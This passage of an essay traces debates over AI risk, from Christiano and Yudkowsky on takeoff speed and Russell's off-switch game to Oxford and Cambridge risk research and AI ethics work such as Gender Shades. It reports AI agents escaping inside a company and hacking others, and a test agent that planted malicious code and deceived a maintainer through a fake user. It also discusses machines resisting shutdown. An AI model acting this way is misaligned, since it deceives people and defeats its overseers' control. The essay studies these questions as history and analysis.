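Paul Christiano, who wrote a paper on logic with Yudkowsky in 2013, belongs to the same lineage. He later led alignment work at the AI company OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that would get high ratings. In 2018 he proposed a measurable definition for the dispute about speed, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be a huge change, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows about 3%.

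In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find out exactly where they disagreed. Christiano argued from economics that if a powerful kind of AI is worth trillions of dollars, many people will try to build it, and somebody will sell a slightly worse version first. The world should therefore see a series of increasingly impressive systems. Yudkowsky pointed to the step from apes to humans, where a fairly small change in the brain led to spaceflight. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected for spaceflight, so it left easy gains that engineers would have found.

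Christiano and Yudkowsky had great trouble finding anything to bet on, because they made similar predictions for the next few years. They differed most clearly over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky's view had made this result about twice as probable, so by Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then have favoured his by about two to one.

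The result is a small amount of evidence, mainly about how soon AI would reach the standard and less about whether progress comes in jumps. DeepMind's systems had missed gold by one point the year before, the kind of near miss one would expect if Christiano's view were right.

### Stuart Russell's version of the problem

Stuart Russell reached a related view from inside academic computer science. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, in the same city as MIRI. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, but he thinks the problem lies in the textbook approach, which researchers followed for decades, of building machines to achieve a fixed objective that a person has written down. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage. A robot told to fetch coffee will also have a reason to disable its off switch, since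 it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. He and his colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel studied this idea in a model called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. But if the robot waits for an owner who knows which case is true, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by letting her decide whether to switch it off. More generally, if the owner knows the action's value U and the robot doesn't, waiting is at least as good on average as acting at once or switching off, because the average of max(U, 0) is never less than the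 larger of 0 and the average of U.

The benefit of waiting disappears when the robot is certain and shrinks when the owner makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so a robot whose owner is wrong more than 40% of the time would do better to ignore her. Yudkowsky's main objection is that a machine that believes it has learned everything it can about human preferences no longer gains anything by deferring. If its beliefs are wrong, it will resist correction when it most needs to be corrected. Russell would reply that designers must never let the machine become that certain. That is sensible, but nobody knows how to guarantee it in a large neural network.

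Both men fear a powerful machine with the wrong objective, but they disagree about how to fix the problem. Russell's version of the worry doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. It also applies fairly well to current systems, because the human ratings used to train them are another imperfect stand-in for what people want.

The agreement between the two Berkeley groups is only partly independent confirmation. Timelines notes that the 2009 edition of Russell's textbook cites Yudkowsky and discusses friendly AI, so Russell knew the argument years before he founded his centre. He also had an older academic source, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines pursuing a purpose their makers had specified badly.

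### Seventeen interviews

By the early 2020s the community had grown far beyond MIRI and no longer agreed on how AI could go wrong. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common account was takeover by a misaligned AI, but only seven people accepted it to some degree, and two rejected it outright. Four expected a very fast takeoff once AI could do AI research, and one thought it unlikely. These figures count only people who raised the subject, so the rest did not necessarily disagree.

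Turner, who had worked on the theorem about keeping options open, was one of the two who rejected the takeover story. He said that AI had not turned out like a genie that twists every wish. A user who briefly asks for a short script usually gets a sensible one, without having to rule out absurd ways of writing it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1%. She was more worried about wealth and power becoming permanently concentrated, which she put at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social rules would destroy trust in banks and courts, much as a rumour can start a bank run.

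Nine of the 17 thought that the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments like those in the Sequences and in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Two complained about MIRI's use of idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that no real computer could run. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI, arguing that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when it did this work. That seems a fair defence of the research, but it does not make the conclusions more reliable.

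Four interviewees said that too many in the movement adopt the opinions of a few leaders, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. This is direct testimony that those leaders had influence, but the interviewees were describing other people, not themselves. The interviewer also approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, which leaves an important gap in the sample. Everyone who took part already accepted that AI might be an existential risk, but they still disagreed widely despite sharing forums, funders and friends.

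At the time of the interviews, two participants found language models less worrying because a model on its own has no long-term goals. Companies have since turned those models into agents that work for hours without supervision.

### The disputes in 2025 and 2026

By 2022, MIRI's leaders had become much more pessimistic. In an April Fools' Day post that year, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In September 2025 he and MIRI's Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book keeps the argument of the 2000s but relies less on an ideal agent that somebody designs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers now grow AI systems through training and cannot see or choose what the systems end up wanting. They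 compare this to evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception. They therefore want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) listed incidents from that summer in which AI agents had got loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies. Christiano used a similar case in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. In a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code to a public software project and then, as Field reports, used a fake user to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The incident is good evidence that a system can treat people as obstacles without anyone telling it to, but weaker evidence for the full takeover story, because the agent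 was pursuing its assigned task and not a goal of its own.

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge as humans are today, and that trying to stop them would be as futile as one person trying to stop the US military. He called it something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

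If superintelligence arrives within a year, Yudkowsky will have been right that takeoff would be fast, even by Christiano's definition, because the world economy has not yet doubled within a four-year period. But Christiano was right that a long series of weaker, commercially valuable systems would come first and give people a good deal of warning. The two men still disagree widely about how likely disaster is. Christiano puts the chance at about 50%, while Yudkowsky's book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have moved much closer on policy, because Christiano now also wants companies to pause, at least until they can protect their models and research from theft.

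Many others have moved in the same direction. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, a fairly sceptical essay, the philosopher Williams (2026) describes rationalists and effective altruists as having largely agreed that AI will soon automate AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence. The part of Hanson's question that remains open is mostly about the world outside the laboratory. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform anything physical. To make the disagreement measurable, she asks how many years of ordinary progress in fields such as batteries and robotics would fit into one calendar year after AI takes over the thinking.

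Even the remaining disagreement about self-improvement is smaller than it was in 2008. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, puts the chance above 50%. They agree that the difference is not huge and that a serious plan is needed either way.

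A large part of the latest shift followed a single report in November 2026 by the evaluation group METR on how fast research was speeding up inside Anthropic. This seems to fit the evidence explanation, since people saw new data and changed their minds together. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same pace for months, and asked why anyone had needed three people from METR to believe it. Readers may sensibly discount what companies say about themselves. They may also have believed METR because it grew out of Christiano's research centre, so the news came from people the community already knew and trusted.

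## Why did Oxford and Cambridge describe existential risk differently?

Nick Bostrom brought the worries of the transhumanist mailing lists into academia when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012. Both studied threats to the survival of civilisation, including AI. Oxford researchers usually estimated separately how likely each threat was to ruin humanity's future, while many at Cambridge studied what makes a civilisation vulnerable, whichever threat strikes first.

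### Philosophers and the long future

According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg lodged in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit in the institute's early days. Parfit had done more than anyone to establish population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may never begin. In 1984 he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could have descendants for millions of years.

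The total view in population ethics holds that adding a happy life makes the world better because it adds wellbeing. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another ten million years. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 500 million future lives on average, but only about 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Many philosophers reject the total view. Jan Narveson, for example, favored making people happier but was neutral about creating more happy people, so most of those 500 million lives would not count as a benefit on his view.

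In *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that the total view favours caution far more than haste. The view does give a reason for haste, because every year before humanity settles other star systems is a year in which people could have been living there. But if civilisation could last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years.

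### Hazards and probabilities

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already classified risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probable they are, with probability defined as the best current subjective estimate. For example, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because nobody could be sure.

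Bostrom then ranked the ways intelligent life could suddenly die out. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind nuclear war and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that somebody switches off.

Researchers have some data on natural hazards. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the risk of natural extinction from the fact that humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/10,000)^200,000, or about one in 500 million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. However, survivors may underestimate past danger, because nobody would be around to study the record if humanity had died out. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, reports that the institute worked on this bias for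 years.

AI has no comparable record. Ord, who had studied under Parfit, nevertheless estimated its risk in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with a chance of one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Ord has explained the AI figure as a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they lose control of their future if they do. Surveys of AI researchers partly supported the first number, but the second was largely his own judgement.

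Even rough figures like these can be useful. Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, so AI would still rank higher if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten. But his judgement could be wrong by more than that. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand had shown in 2010 that when scientists calculate a tiny risk, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is often larger than the risk itself.

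### From superintelligence to governance

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). The book focuses on the possibility that one system, or the project that controls it, gets so far ahead that nobody else can stop it. While Bostrom was writing, the institute hired two researchers to work on technical safety.

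The institute's researchers also concluded that a safe design would be little use if developers chose not to use it. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of a race between AI teams, assuming that a team can go faster by taking less care. They found that teams are more tempted to do so when the winner takes everything. In 2017 Allan Dafoe came to Oxford to start a programme on AI governance. The programme studied competition between companies and states, and became the institute's largest team. Examining hazards one by one had therefore led some of the institute's researchers to study the social conditions that make a hazard worse.

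### Cambridge borrows from disaster research

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn founded the Cambridge centre, which brought in people from many sciences. In 2018, a group there that classified global catastrophes included an ecologist, a conservation biologist and an expert in disaster law. According to Beard and Torres, the group asked which vital system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it.

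Sorting risks this way can reveal connections that are hard to see in a list of hazards. A huge volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact and the burning cities of a nuclear war can all fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way to feed people without much sunlight would help against all three.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024), first presented at a Cambridge conference in 2016, took a formula from disaster research: risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure. In an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, the vulnerability is badly built houses, and the exposure is the people living in those houses near the fault. Nobody can prevent the earthquake, but a city can enforce its building rules. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Ord's approach with later work that adds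 a fourth element, response, which can reduce the damage or, if clumsy, add to it.

The formula is a checklist of places to intervene. Its multiplication signs shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody has a unit for a society's vulnerability. It therefore can't be used to decide whether AI deserves more money than climate change, which is the kind of question Ord meant to answer with his numbers.

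### One AI system, two analyses

Suppose AI agents run most countries' electricity grids, and all of them are copies of one company's model. An analyst using Ord's approach would ask how this could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. She might estimate a 20% chance that the agents become capable of a takeover, a 10% chance that they then attempt one, and a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds, which makes 1% overall. She would also consider a faulty update that blacks out several continents for months. That could kill hundreds of millions of people, but the survivors would probably rebuild, so she might put its chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects at one in 10,000. By these estimates, the existential risk from a takeover is a hundred times greater, so she would spend most of her budget on alignment.

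A second analyst, using the Cambridge approach, would start with the world's dependence on a single model. The hazard could be a faulty update, a hacker or a misaligned agent. Everyone whose electricity depends on the model is exposed, and one vulnerability is that some hospitals and water pumps have no generators. The response depends on whether engineers still know how to restart a grid by hand. He would recommend a second supplier, spare generators and regular drills, because they help with all three hazards.

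Both analysts would test the model thoroughly but spend the rest of the money differently. Which of them is right depends largely on how capable the agents become. Generators and drills would save many lives after a faulty update, but a superintelligence trying to take over could plan around them. If the agents never become that powerful, the first analyst will have spent most of her money on the wrong problem. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore have good reason to prefer the first approach, as do people who expect slower progress to prefer the second.

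The first analyst can also include indirect routes. If a long blackout made nuclear war more likely, she could add that to her estimate. Ord does something similar with what he calls risk factors, such as war between great powers, which make other catastrophes more likely. But the analyst has to think of each route first, and each one adds another guess to her estimate.

Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which could affect risk by several routes at once. An analyst who looked only at pandemics would see just the benefit, that it could catch someone who is engineering one. But it could also show a dictator whom to arrest, and reveal where a rival state hides its nuclear weapons, which might tempt someone to strike first.

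### "Democratising Risk" and the replies

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre published *Democratising Risk*, the best-known criticism of the Oxford approach. They called that approach techno-utopian and traced it to transhumanism, the total view, and a strong form of longtermism, which holds that the effects of present choices on the far future matter most.

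Cremer and Kemp objected that the usual definition of existential risk depends on a contested ideal, since the human potential Bostrom wants to protect includes advanced technology. A peaceful farming society that lasted a million years without developing it might therefore count as a disaster. They also thought the field focused too much on single hazards, relied too much on weakly supported probabilities, and made too little use of knowledge about risk from other disciplines.

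Cremer and Kemp objected on political grounds that a small and unrepresentative group was deciding which futures to protect. Someone who believes trillions of lives are at stake could justify extreme measures, such as the worldwide surveillance Bostrom had discussed in 2019. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of methods and more public deliberation. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some colleagues had discouraged them from publishing, partly for fear that people would lose funding. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied there that he was sorry about this and would be glad to see such criticism funded.

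Scott Alexander gave a more substantial answer in 2022, though his essay was not aimed only at their paper. He argued that nobody needs longtermism to worry about existential risk, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill the people reading about it. Even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This is a strong defence of working to prevent extinction, but Oxford researchers still need something like Parfit's argument to justify ranking a disaster that kills everyone far above one that kills half of humanity.

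The demand for democracy is harder to assess. Citizens should surely have a say in how much risk a company may impose on them, but a vote can't establish whether an AI system will resist being shut down. People not yet born can't vote, and Oxford's philosophers were trying to speak for them. I think the criticism of the method is the strongest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the politics.

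### Slower routes to disaster

Researchers outside Cambridge also looked for dangers with no single culprit. In 2020, Andrew Critch in Berkeley and David Krueger in Montreal published a research agenda that sorted problems by how many people and AI systems they involve. Most alignment research deals with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger were more worried about cases with many of each, because every system could satisfy its owner while the systems together produced a result that no owner wanted.

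Critch later illustrated this with automated companies that trade mostly with one another and slowly use up resources that people need to live. Paul Christiano objected that owners with properly aligned assistants would hear about the danger and could ask those assistants to negotiate a solution, so the story assumes that alignment has failed. His objection is good if owners can wait for an agreement, but weaker if any company that waits loses its business to a rival.

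The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe comes suddenly, typically from a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption weaken institutions for years, until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. Her account links harms that AI ethics researchers already study to the collapse that safety researchers fear.

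Nobody knows how much damage a society can take before it collapses. Societies have recovered from world wars and depressions, so a growing list of harms doesn't prove that collapse is near. Ecologists have found that some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Researchers could look for the same sign in institutions, for example by measuring whether public trust takes longer to return after each large AI-driven fraud.

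*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-wrote with Jan Kulveit and others, describes how people could lose influence without a collapse, even while the economy keeps growing. Today voters can restrain a government, which can in turn restrain companies. Kulveit and his colleagues fear that AI will replace people in the economy, politics and culture at the same time, so that none of the three can correct the others.

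Critics answer that people would still own the companies and could vote for a share of the profits. Kulveit has compared some of these answers to a shell game, in which someone asked about the economy relies on the government and, when asked about the government, relies on voters or culture. Oil states provide some evidence for each side. Several governments that live on oil revenue pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway's still responds to its citizens, perhaps because the country was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions could help, although even Norway has always needed its citizens' work.

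### How different were the two cities?

The two institutes had close ties from the start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the Oxford institute, helped set up the Cambridge centre and became its first executive director. Sandberg calls them "sibling institutes". Researchers from both worked on a 2018 report about malicious uses of AI and a 2021 report on Britain's preparations for extreme risks. According to Beard and Torres, effective altruism supported both institutes. They also stress that many researchers moved between the approaches without feeling that they had changed their minds.

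Neither approach was exclusive to one city. Liu, Lauta and Maas worked in Copenhagen, and Bostrom was at Yale when his 2002 paper appeared. That paper also has a category, "whimpers", for slow failures in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things people value. At Oxford, Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that companies would probably build many specialised AI services and have little need for a single agent with its own goals. A year later, Sandberg and two colleagues divided protection against extinction into prevention, response and resilience, which is close to the Cambridge approach.

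Cambridge researchers made lists and estimates too. *The cartography of global catastrophic governance* (Kemp and Rhodes, 2020) is organised around eight hazards and two drivers. Kemp criticised the focus on hazards a year later. *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by SJ Beard and Tom Hobson, has a chapter on methods for estimating how likely existential hazards are. In *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the field to study both sudden disasters and slow collapse.

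The difference in emphasis was still real, and hiring probably explains much of it. The Oxford institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to make senior appointments from other disciplines. Its one large project on systemic risk came from the insurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether it was dangerous for the whole industry to rely on the same few catastrophe models. That concern is similar to the one about a single AI model on every grid, but Sandberg writes that the work "was not a natural fit". The researchers mostly preferred other questions, and the institute handed the project to another group.

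### After the institute closed

The Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's slow bureaucracy but admits that he and his colleagues neglected university politics. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, thought that being uncooperative had badly hurt the institute. The Global Priorities Institute, which did related work in the same faculty, stayed open longer, so the institute probably did not close because of its subject alone.

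The institute's reputation had also suffered. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropian list in 1996. The university investigated and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. According to Ough, Bostrom said the university had denied any connection between the email and the closure.

By then many of the institute's people had left. Dafoe's governance programme became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021. Jan Leike, who had worked on alignment at the institute, later joined OpenAI and then Anthropic. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, and Sandberg joined a new centre for research on the long-term future. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI.

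*Gradual Disempowerment* is the best-known structural account of AI risk. Its lead author, Kulveit, spent 2018 to 2023 at the Oxford institute, the supposed home of the opposite approach.

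## How did AI ethics researchers come to put present harm first?

AI ethics researchers began with people already harmed by computer systems, such as defendants and job applicants, while researchers at Oxford and Cambridge mostly studied disasters that had not happened yet. The ethics researchers asked who had built a system, who had bought it, and whether the people it was used to judge could complain. Sociologists and lawyers had asked such questions for decades before anyone applied them to machine learning.

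### From the courts to a computer science conference

Science and technology studies examines how societies and their tools shape each other. In 1980 Langdon Winner, one of the field's best-known writers, argued that a design can settle a political question without a vote. His example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he said kept buses, and therefore many poor and Black New Yorkers, away from a public beach. Historians have since questioned whether the planner intended this, but low bridges block buses either way. AI ethics researchers later took the same view of software, arguing that it can exclude people whether or not its designers intend it to.

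Another idea came from a lawsuit that a US court rejected in 1976. Five Black women had claimed that General Motors discriminated against them. The company had hired women and it had hired Black people, so the court saw neither sex discrimination nor race discrimination. In 1989 Kimberlé Crenshaw, a founder of critical race theory, pointed out that the women hired in the relevant years were white. Separate totals for women and for Black people had hidden what happened to Black women. Crenshaw called this overlap of race and sex discrimination intersectionality.

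Computer scientists reached similar questions through mathematics. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program US courts used to predict who would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had wrongly labelled about 45% of Black people as high-risk, compared with 23% of white people. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect program usually cannot be fair in both senses when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

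Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who did not reoffend. In group B it flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10% of those who did not reoffend. A better program would make fewer mistakes, but as long as it makes some, people have to decide which kind of fairness matters more. They also have to ask whether the records measure crime or mostly where the police look for it.

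The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists now discuss these questions, grew out of a small workshop that Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt started in 2014. It first met as a separate conference in New York in February 2018 and took its current name later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 937 FAccT papers by July 2025.

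New York already had a community to draw on. In 2014, danah boyd had founded the research institute Data & Society there, and in 2017 Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. All three had worked for Microsoft or Google, so the school grew partly from within the industry it criticised.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini was a student at the MIT Media Lab, near Boston, when she found that face-detection software worked on her only when she wore a white mask. Her 2017 master's thesis, listed on the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page, examined how such systems treat different groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) grew out of this work and became the best-known paper of the first conference. Timnit Gebru was then a computer scientist at Microsoft Research.

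Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets contained too few dark-skinned women to be informative. In one set released by the US government, dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people, so a program could misjudge every one of them and still score 95.6%. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen because their parliaments had many women and their populations had very different skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decisions on skin type using a six-point medical scale, and the researchers divided the faces into four groups.

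In April and May 2017 the programs gave the wrong gender to the following shares of faces:

| Company | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's program misclassified about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women as men, but only about one of 385 lighter-skinned men as a woman. As in the General Motors case, separate totals for women and for dark-skinned people would have hidden how much worse the results were for darker-skinned women.

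The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the members had a wide range of skin colours. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. That makes poor photographs an unlikely explanation, although the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women for comparison.

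The audit could not show why the programs failed, because the companies did not say what training data they had used. But Buolamwini and Gebru could criticise the companies without knowing the technical cause. None of the three had published results on existing tests in its documentation, and two researchers with public photographs had found a large failure. The companies could have looked for the problem themselves and told their customers. Buolamwini and Gebru define accountability as reporting performance for each group and actively working to close the gaps, so a company that only improves its program does part of what they ask.

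The audit is weaker evidence about policing. It tested how well software guesses someone's gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a name, and it did not measure wrongful arrests. It cites other research on police use of face recognition, but that research has to be judged separately.

Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen since 2017, to about 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon's program, which the first test had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. In 2019 a US government laboratory tested 189 face-recognition programs and found that many confused two different people far more often when the people were Black or Asian.

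In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to US police, at least temporarily. The protests probably influenced the timing more than the audit did, but the audit had given the companies' critics something specific to cite. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification. Many AI ethics researchers preferred this to making the program more accurate, because if face recognition worked equally well on everyone, the police could use it to watch anyone.

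### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure

Emily Bender, of the University of Washington in Seattle, joined the school from linguistics. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two islanders send each other. It chats convincingly until a bear attacks one islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick, so it cannot help. Bender and Koller concluded that a program that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means.

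Bender, Gebru and two colleagues then wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which appeared at FAccT in March 2021. A stochastic parrot is a model that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. The paper warned that training large models uses a lot of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change would benefit least from them. It also argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily diverse. For example, OpenAI had chosen pages for one model by following links from the forum Reddit, where about two thirds of American users were men.

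Finally, the paper warned that people would trust fluent text too much. In 2017, for example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

The warnings about data and misplaced trust have held up well, but the octopus thought experiment is a poor guide to what language models can do now. People have written so much about sticks, bears and weapons that a current model would give the islander sensible advice. Models also now learn from pictures and from trial and error. Bender may still be right that this is not understanding, but a program can do someone's job or break into a network whether or not it understands anything. This matters for the wider dispute because a researcher who thinks language models merely imitate text will find a takeover hard to believe.

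Gebru had moved to Google, where she led a team on AI ethics with Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for complying, including an account of who had objected and why, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents.

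FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship that spring. In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose staff work from several countries and do not depend on a technology company.

Collins would expect a school to become more united when it has a clear opponent, which in this case was Google, not the AI safety community. The affair convinced many researchers that a company would not tolerate serious criticism of its main product from its own staff. It did not start researchers' interest in present harm, since *Gender Shades* had come out almost three years earlier.

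### Does fear of extinction distract from present harm?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on existential risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors replied within days that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds and left out what companies were already doing to workers, artists and minorities.

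The distraction argument, as Roytburg and Miller call it, is that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely catastrophes takes them away from people whom AI is already harming and delays justice for them. Some critics add that fear of catastrophe benefits AI companies, because a firm that says its product might end the world also advertises the product's power, and because a hearing about superintelligence leaves less time for questions about underpaid data workers.

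Roytburg and Miller also describe engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusion often don't specify what to change when training a model. *Gender Shades* answers that complaint well because it gave three companies a number to reduce, but much of the field's work on institutions provides no such number.

The distraction argument cannot show which danger deserves priority without an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance is tiny, money spent on preventing one may well be wasted. But if Christiano's estimate of even odds is roughly right, people who now suffer from biased software are also among those who could lose everything, and focusing on present harm could itself be called a distraction.

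Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about AI catastrophe crowds out worry about present harm in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present effects or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. In every group, people were more concerned about present harm than about catastrophe. Erich Grunewald, a writer sympathetic to AI safety, looked at policy, web searches and fundraising in 2023 and also found little sign that concern about catastrophe had drawn attention or money away from present harm.

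These results count against the argument as a claim about public opinion. They are weaker evidence about governments, where ministers have limited time and agencies have limited staff. One example from Britain supports the critics. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias. But the example is ambiguous, because British ministers may have been trying to please the new American government, which was hostile to work on bias.

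### TESCREAL

In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, attacked the origins of AI safety. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, money and an ideal of perfected humanity that descends from eugenics. The main link they cite is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959. In their view, this ideal drives both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the fear of it.

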